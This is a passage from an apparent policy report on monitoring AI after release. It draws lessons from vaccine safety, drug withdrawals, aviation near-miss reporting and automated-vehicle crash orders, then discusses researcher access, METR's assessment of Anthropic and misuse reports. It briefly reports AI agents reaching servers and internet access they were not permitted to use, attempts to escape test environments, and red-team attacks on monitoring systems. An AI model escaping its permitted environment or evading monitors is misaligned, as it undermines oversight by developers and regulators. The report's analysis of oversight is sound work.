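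By April 21 reviewers had confirmed 15 cases of clotting with low platelets, 12 of them with clots in the brain. Recorded doses had risen by only about a sixth since the day before the pause, so some of the increase in cases probably came from doctors who now knew what to look for. The warning also helped patients directly, because doctors who recognized the syndrome could avoid heparin, a common clot drug that should not be used to treat it.

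On April 23 the government's vaccine advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination with a warning. Models suggested that six more months of use would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 and cause about 26 cases of the syndrome. The balance was closer for younger women. A million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six deaths and 297 hospital admissions and cause seven cases, while a million given to women of 50 or over would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case. The four who voted no wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The pause lasted only ten days, but the share of adults willing to take this vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by April 19.

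### From the first death to withdrawal

Drugs often stay on the market for years after the first reported death. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1950 and 2013 at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, 15% in the second year, and 47% after more than two years. Reports of a first death now come sooner after a drug's launch, but the delay between that report and withdrawal has not shortened in 60 years.

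The evidence behind these decisions was mostly weak. Case reports were the basis for 83% of the withdrawals, and only eight rested on randomised comparisons. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a wider study covering any kind of harmful reaction, found that 72% of the 462 withdrawals relied on anecdotal reports. Of 63 suspected reactions that doctors described in five medical journals in 1997, 52 received no further detailed study, so a regulator who waits for proof may never get it.

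Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that companies and regulators could have avoided some deaths, and they recommend considering early suspension. Their sample contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it cannot show what patients would lose under such a policy. Deaths have been wrongly attributed to other drugs, and suspending every drug at the first report would have deprived patients of those drugs too.

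Regulators can also disagree when they have similar evidence. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States at first only required doctors to monitor patients' livers more closely. The first death linked to the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, but Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

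### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, crashed into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew told their company, but airlines had no way to pass such warnings to one another. If the United crew had been able to file a report to a shared system within ten days, other airlines would have had about a month to warn their pilots.

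The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to close this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it confidential accounts of errors and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces aviation rules, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA, an association of private pilots, this arrangement separates the people who report lapses from the agency that could punish them.

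NASA's staff screen each report, match it with others about the same event and remove identifying details before it enters a public database. Pilots who report within ten days can get protection from fines and from action against their licence, unless the report concerns an accident or a deliberate violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA must also not have found that the pilot broke its rules in the previous five years.

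This produces candour because even a selfish pilot gains by reporting. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and a suspended licence would cost the pilot $20,000. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $1,000. Confessing to an agency that punishes would cost the full $20,000, but filing a report with NASA takes a few minutes and removes most of the $1,000 risk. Pilots also have a stake in fixing the problem, because they could be aboard if it later caused a crash.

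Pilots were sceptical of the promise of confidentiality in the early years, by AOPA's account, but NASA states that its Aviation Safety Reporting System has never revealed a reporter's identity. By September 2017, according to NASA, the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports, at a rate of about 378 every working day, and had sent out more than 6,350 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 234 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful, since researchers, airlines and manufacturers search the database up to 36,000 times a year.

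Voluntary reporting encouraged by immunity cannot measure how common a mistake is. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistic based on the number of reports. Pilots have most reason to report errors for which the FAA might punish them, so the mix of reports partly reflects what the FAA enforces. Removing names also means that nobody can later ask the reporter new questions.

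### Crashes involving automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Until then, manufacturers had filed only quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, and only after someone alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems.

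The order covers driverless cars as well as assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough, for instance if it killed someone or inflated an airbag. A crash still counts if the system switched itself off just before impact. The company does not have to establish whether the software was at fault, and it must report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it.

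Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes. Since June 2025 they have had five days, with monthly reports for less serious crashes of driverless cars. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact officials at once about notable crashes. When a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, NHTSA (2026) heard from the company the same day and received the formal report on January 28. The agency expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year, costing companies about $2.4 million in staff time, or roughly $250 per submission.

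The order's largest result so far concerns Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes, 510 of them reported under the order in about a year. The investigation began separately, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, but the order supplied many more cases. These supported the conclusions investigators had drawn from more detailed records of earlier crashes.

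In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed 14 people in total. In 109 cases, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. The investigators concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. In December 2023, almost two and a half years after the order began, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that nearly 99% had received it by July 2025. By then, NHTSA had opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

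Investigators reached this finding without a reliable crash rate. The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Some manufacturers receive data from a car automatically after a crash, while others learn of the crash only if the owner complains, so a company with better monitoring can look more dangerous. Even Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA therefore also examined how individual crashes happened and whether a driver could have avoided them.

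The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies may ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in the filings in November 2026, but the redactions limit what outsiders can learn from such records. NHTSA is also investigating long delays in Tesla's crash reports, and it believes gaps in the company's internal data may have led to under-reporting of crashes in fog and sun glare, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

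A crash-reporting rule also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the footage prompted an investigation, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar cases, one of them while a student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt, so the crash order did not apply. NHTSA inferred that there had probably been other cases because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles.

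Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, about three months after the broadcast. But most of the violations investigators identified took place after the update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 to find out why, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Driverless cars have also blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes. In July 2026 NHTSA warned their developers of a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

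### What carries over to AI

The crash order's simple trigger would suit AI agents. A car company needs to know whether the system was running and whether an airbag inflated, whereas California asks AI developers to judge whether a model's deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A rule closer to NHTSA's could require a report whenever an agent in training or testing reached a computer not on its permitted list, whatever the reason. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw internet access that the company had not allowed, about six weeks before its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. The rule would generate many trivial reports, but officials could follow NHTSA and collect the minor ones monthly.

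NHTSA's experience with its one-day deadline suggests that New York's 72-hour deadline will achieve little unless the state's new office can respond that quickly. In 2025, NHTSA also changed its crash order to reduce paperwork, so that companies with no crashes to report no longer had to confirm this every month. AI regulators perhaps should not copy that change. When an AI developer reports nothing, California's emergency office cannot tell whether anything happened. Only a few companies train frontier models, so requiring a regular signed statement from each would add little paperwork, and a company could no longer hide an incident just by staying silent.

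Mandatory reports work fairly well for car crashes because a crash usually leaves evidence that other people can find, such as a police record or an injured passenger. A pilot's near miss may be known only to the crew, so aviation relies instead on protecting people who report. AI incidents include both kinds. If an agent steals money, there is a victim, but an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment appears only in the developer's logs. The aviation model suits such attempts better, and it implies that the body receiving reports should not also impose fines. New York's office lacks that separation because it can forward reports to the attorney general.

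It is less clear that the aviation bargain would persuade an AI company. Pilots value protection from licence suspension highly, but a company fears lawsuits and bad publicity more than a $1 million fine. The bargain might appeal more to individual engineers, who could describe a mistake that their managers would rather not report. They would need protection from their employer as well as from the state. Anonymity would be hard to provide, because an account of an unusual training failure might narrow its author down to a few dozen people, whereas a pilot's report is one of hundreds filed that day.

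Regulators could use the proportional reporting ratio for consumer chatbots, which might generate many reports, but not for rare laboratory incidents. It would work only if the reports described harms in shared terms and named the product, and many entries in AI incident databases do not meet these conditions.

Frequent updates create a further difficulty, because a chatbot can change under the same name, whereas a vaccine dose in April is the same product as one in March. Suppose five versions receive equal numbers of reports, and one has a ratio of 10 while the others have a ratio of 1. Pooling them gives a ratio of only 2.8, while separating them leaves a fifth as many reports for each. Investigations as long as the one into Autopilot could also outlast several generations of models. Their findings would still be useful if newer models shared the fault, as Waymo's updated software apparently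 did. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can then correct it for every user at once, but it cannot do that for copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

Many harms that people attribute to AI also lack a recognisable injury. Officials noticed 15 cases of clotting among about 8 million doses because almost nobody gets that combination of symptoms otherwise. Suppose 8 million people use a chatbot and 5% of them, or 400,000, would become depressed in a given year anyway. If the chatbot caused depression in another 1,500 people, 100 times the number of clotting cases, the total would rise by less than 0.4%. A doctor treating one of those 1,500 would have little reason to suspect the chatbot, and the patient might never mention using it.

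## Access for outside researchers and evaluators

Doctors may miss a chatbot's effect on depression, but the company that runs the chatbot could look for one by comparing heavy and light users. Outside researchers could do the same if the company or the law let them see the data. Outsiders' access ranges from a customer's account to weeks of work inside the developer.

### From ordinary use to staff on site

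Suppose researchers suspect that a chatbot makes lonely people more depressed. With an ordinary account, they can learn how it usually replies to someone who sounds lonely, and anyone can repeat the conversation to check. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki needed no more access than this, because the wiki keeps a public history of edits. But a company's terms may forbid customers from probing for bad behaviour, and the company can close the accounts of people who try.

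Protected testing removes that threat. Researchers can pose as thousands of distressed users and try hard to get past the safeguards to learn how badly the chatbot can behave. They still don't know whether it has behaved that way with any real user.

To find that out they need data on how many people turn to the chatbot when they are lonely, what it tells them and perhaps how they fare afterwards. It would still be hard to establish cause, since lonely people may simply use the chatbot more. The company may already have better evidence. If it once gave a new version to a random half of its users, comparing the two halves would be close to a clinical trial.

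Only internal records would show that such an experiment took place, what staff concluded from it and whether they knew before release. These records also cover the company's unreleased models, which customers cannot test.

Outside staff working on site can check whether the records match what happens in practice. A document may state that a company monitors its AI agents, but someone has to attack the monitor to learn whether it works. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In one, published in March, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring system. In the other, published in October, another METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

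### Protection for people who test models

To test whether a model will help write a phishing email, a researcher has to ask it for one, as a criminal would. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, report that some researchers fear companies will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they do this work or publish it. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Some companies give selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues think these programmes are underfunded, too narrow in whom they admit and not independent of the companies' interests.

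"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that major developers commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith public interest research from legal reprisal, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbor is harder to provide because an automated filter cannot detect good faith. A company could let universities vouch for researchers in advance, or restore accounts on appeal.

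Criminals might pose as researchers, so a safe harbor needs conditions, such as leaving other people's data alone and reporting serious flaws before publishing them. With those conditions the added danger seems small, since a safe harbor protects testers without changing what the model will answer. It also binds only the company that grants it, so if a test agent strayed onto somebody else's server, the server's owner could still sue.

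In 2025 Longpre and colleagues examined how testers should report the flaws they find in AI systems. Software security usually relies on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the fault, and then publishes. This is harder with AI because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that defeats the safeguards on five companies' models, tells one company, and publishes once that company has fixed the problem. Anyone who reads the report can then use the phrase on the other four models. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone it concerns.

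Protections for outside researchers have been adopted only in part. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories not to take legal action against independent evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The Frontier Model Forum lets its member companies warn one another, but university researchers are not members. American states have done less. The special whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect a developer's employees, so they do not help an outsider who loses an account.

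### Europe's right to platform data

A safe harbor protects people who study what they can already access, but it does not make companies share data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, lets regulators compel the largest platforms and search engines to share internal data with approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections. Earlier research depended on what platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

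Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If so, they ask the platform for it directly. For internal data, they apply to a regulator through an EU portal, explaining which data they need, which risk they want to study and how they will keep the data secure. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

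A Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that each member state appoints, vets the application. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the decision, and for many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere can still apply through their own national coordinator. If the deciding coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request and sets the "technical, legal and organisational arrangements" for access, in the words of Agence Europe.

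The platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to rule, so a platform cannot withhold data simply by claiming trade secrets. The coordinator can address privacy in a similar way, for instance by letting researchers run calculations on a secure system without copying anyone's records.

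Researchers also need to know that data exist before they can request them. On July 2, 2025, the European Commission published detailed rules on what platforms and coordinators must make public to help people apply.

Those rules took effect in late October 2025. National regulators were only beginning to assess the first wave of applications in February 2026, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase*. In March, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own rejected request in *If at first you don't succeed* so that other applicants could learn from it. On May 19, almost seven months after the rules took effect, the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A portal and a procedure were in place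 by then, but the first requests to platforms were only getting under way. Before the rules existed, 116 researchers had answered a survey by the Irish regulator about their needs, so lack of interest does not explain the delay.

The DSA's right of access covers little of the AI industry. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, the duty to provide access applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. A standalone chatbot is not covered unless the Commission designates it, and a model that a company sells to other businesses probably fits neither category. A chatbot built into a designated social network is more likely to be covered. Even then, researchers could ask how the service affects people in the EU, but probably not whether the developer's agents had escaped a test environment.

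Chatbots also create a harder privacy problem than social networks do. Much of what people post on social networks is already public, but chatbot conversations are private, so the simpler option of using public data is of little use. A researcher studying depression would need conversations in which people describe their illness, their job and their divorce, and removing names does not hide who someone is when those details remain.

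### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outsiders have no comparable right to see the records of how companies develop their models, so they usually need an invitation. Anthropic, for example, invited METR to investigate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Outsiders care about this because a company whose models help build better models might acquire dangerous abilities sooner than anyone had prepared for.

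METR had tried to judge this before with less information. It reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the argument did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and broad categories of its questions. METR could identify the weak evidence but had no better evidence to replace it. In July a METR researcher, Kwa, tried to estimate the effect from figures Anthropic had published. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions, and internal data could have settled part of that dispute.

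METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff working full-time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and historical data on how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents, surveys in which staff estimated their own gains, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. METR held about 15 interviews and talked frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information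 it considered too sensitive.

### What METR estimated

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. The scores of Anthropic's models on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'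 are.

The public documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR had access to newer models that Anthropic had not released, and got a higher figure by including them. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, a reading that the unreleased models rule out.

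METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading of that share, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. If the rate actually rose only to 1.3, AI contributed about 0.24.

Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the answers came from casual Slack polls and an individual's gain can differ from the whole company's. A commenter on Kwa's post explained the gap by arguing that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI does not speed up that half, even instant coding can at most double their output.

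The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if automating more research tasks makes progress faster still. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

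### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything nonpublic, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included METR's analysis of the possible obstacles. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

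METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal, because some of the evidence is hidden. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, since much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. METR's own team disagreed, and the estimate of a doubling is the view of most of the staff on the project, so other experts with the same documents might have chosen a different number.

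Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. The concern about giving others a roadmap is a good reason to redact if the methods are easy to copy. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it alone decided which details to withhold.

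METR's lighter assignments involved far fewer redactions. In a spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, almost none of the redacted information mattered to METR's conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but removed nothing. Companies have less reason to censor evaluators who have learned little that a rival would want, so a lack of redactions may reflect shallow access.

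### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

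KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was true if the central estimate was right, so someone checking only for false statements would have passed it. But a reader could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

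The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not have made that judgment from the public report.

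### Access that a company can refuse

Anthropic deserves credit for allowing an investigation that produced an unflattering finding, and it has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But it set the terms of the investigation, as OpenAI did when it limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face breach. Donor funding and a conflict-of-interest policy protect METR from financial pressure, but it still needs companies to invite it back.

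Legal powers could reduce that dependence, as Illinois's audit law will for compliance checks. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Officials or a second group of experts could read the material confidentially and check METR's interpretation without publishing the methods that worry McCandlish.

Giving more outsiders access to a developer's secrets would also give thieves more targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds more of a developer's secrets needs security closer to the developer's, which is expensive for a non-profit and even harder for a university department.

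## Measuring AI use and harm after release

Post-deployment monitoring can measure what people do with AI, what bad outcomes occur among users, and how many of those outcomes AI caused. A school, for example, can count how many pupils use a chatbot for homework and how many of those pupils fail an exam. To know how many failed because of the chatbot, it would also need to know how many would have passed without it. AI companies have become fairly good at measuring use, but people often mistake figures on use for evidence of harm.

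### What people ask chatbots to do

Companies hold the conversations that would show how people use their chatbots. But those conversations can contain private details, such as users' illnesses and employers, and no company could read millions of messages a day by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic uses language models to read them.

Suppose a woman asks Claude how to care for her father, who has dementia and lives in a small village. Clio's model first writes a short description, such as "asks for advice on caring for an elderly parent", leaving out anything that could identify her. Software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, and uses the lists to group the descriptions. A model writes a title and summary for each group based on samples from it. Clio discards any group that comes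 from too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Anthropic's analysts see only the remaining groups.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. Its summaries are free text, which makes it difficult to guarantee privacy mathematically. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like these.

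The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide rare dangers. If five people used Claude to plan similar attacks, their conversations might form a group too small for analysts to see. Clio does reveal misuse on a larger scale, such as a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts.

OpenAI uses a similar approach. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details and language models classified the messages, so no researcher read them. In June 2025 people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day from consumer accounts, and 73% of these were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 1.9% of the sampled messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The researchers call this share fairly small, but at the June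 2025 volume it would be about 50 million messages a day.

An earlier, widely cited ranking put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Its compiler used forum posts and articles, which Chatterji and colleagues think gave an unrepresentative picture. Their own sample leaves out people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These choices are reasonable, but they exclude children and the attackers whom OpenAI has caught, two groups that lawmakers worry about most.

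One company's figures may not apply to another's users. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but a third of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. A company's figures can also miss much of its own business. OpenAI now updates its data regularly, and the latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding product Codex, so it shows little of what agents do at work.

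Anthropic used to study one week of conversations at a time for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, but now samples conversations every day (Anthropic, 2026). Personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical advice. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Patterns like this are a useful check on the method, because analysts already know the date of the deadline.

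In the same report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegating may improve people's prospects, but people with secure jobs may also feel freer to delegate, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Even so, this method relates AI use to something outside the conversation. A company could also ask users about their health and link the answers to their sessions.

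### What agents can do

AI agents act through tools, such as a browser tool for booking a flight or a payment tool for sending money. Most major developers support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, and programmers publish tools for it on public websites. Stein (2026) counted these tools for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How are AI agents used?*

Stein found 73,338 possible servers, small programs that each package one or more tools. Removing duplicates, servers without clear tool descriptions and entries that were not servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model labelled each tool by whether it reads data, analyses data or acts on something. Stein used monthly downloads as a rough measure of popularity. From November 2024 to February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that act rose from about a quarter to 65%. Software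 development accounted for 90% of downloads.

Finance is a smaller category, but regulators have reason to watch it. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to the AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a project it worked on with the Bank of England. These servers were concentrated in cryptocurrency, where mistaken transfers may be irreversible. Public tools can give regulators early notice. For example, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own in April and August 2025.

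Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and downloads don't directly measure use. A programmer who installs a browser tool on a new virtual machine every morning adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that installs it once and runs it all year adds one. Tools that run on a remote server may add none. Stein cautions that the figures might mostly show what developers are trying out.

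The model's labels also vary in reliability. Human reviewers agreed well with the model about whether a tool acts (kappa 0.7). They agreed much less about whether it works in an unconstrained environment such as the open web (kappa 0.3), so the estimate that such tools make up about half of downloads is rougher. None of the data show how many payments went wrong. A regulator could use the study to decide where to look for losses, but would still need loss figures from banks and their customers.

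### How attackers use AI

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that researchers knew strikingly little about how attackers use AI. AI companies have since published some of this information.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20, so defenders can no longer infer much about attackers' skill from the number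 of techniques they use.

The figures cover only attackers Anthropic caught through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and only the cases with enough detail to analyse. If its filters became better at recognising advanced attacks, the share of medium-risk accounts would rise even if attackers had not changed. The figures also describe what people asked Claude to do, and many of the attacks may have failed.

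Anthropic's longer case studies are even less representative. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents the cases Anthropic calls the most notable and novel it has found. For the cyber cases, Anthropic tries to estimate how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth. Officials need this comparison to judge marginal risk, but investigators can observe only the attack that took place and have to infer what the same people would have done without AI.

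OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two influence campaigns. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In these reports, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event happened. After Polish media covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

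The same campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original writing by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Iranian campaign relied more on AI for its content. It used ChatGPT to polish articles under seven invented bylines and pitch them to editors, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of them.

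OpenAI rated the Russian campaign at the second-highest level of a scale researchers use to rate the impact of influence operations, its first case at that level. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI did not say how many accounts were involved and could not confirm everything the operators claimed. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for. So OpenAI has good evidence of what they used ChatGPT for and some evidence of what followed. It has much less evidence that the results depended on AI, because people could have impersonated a Peruvian education office without a chatbot. ChatGPT may even have hurt the campaign, since the reports helped OpenAI catch the operators.

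Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is therefore partly out of date. We now know quite a lot about what the attackers who get caught ask the most popular commercial models to do. We don't know how many others there are, how often they succeed, or what they do elsewhere. Attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports, so each company may see only part of it. Someone who expects a ban can switch to an open-weight model and avoid the developer's monitoring. Police and companies that suffer attacks could fill some of these gaps by recording whether they found signs of AI.

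### Chatbots and suicidal users

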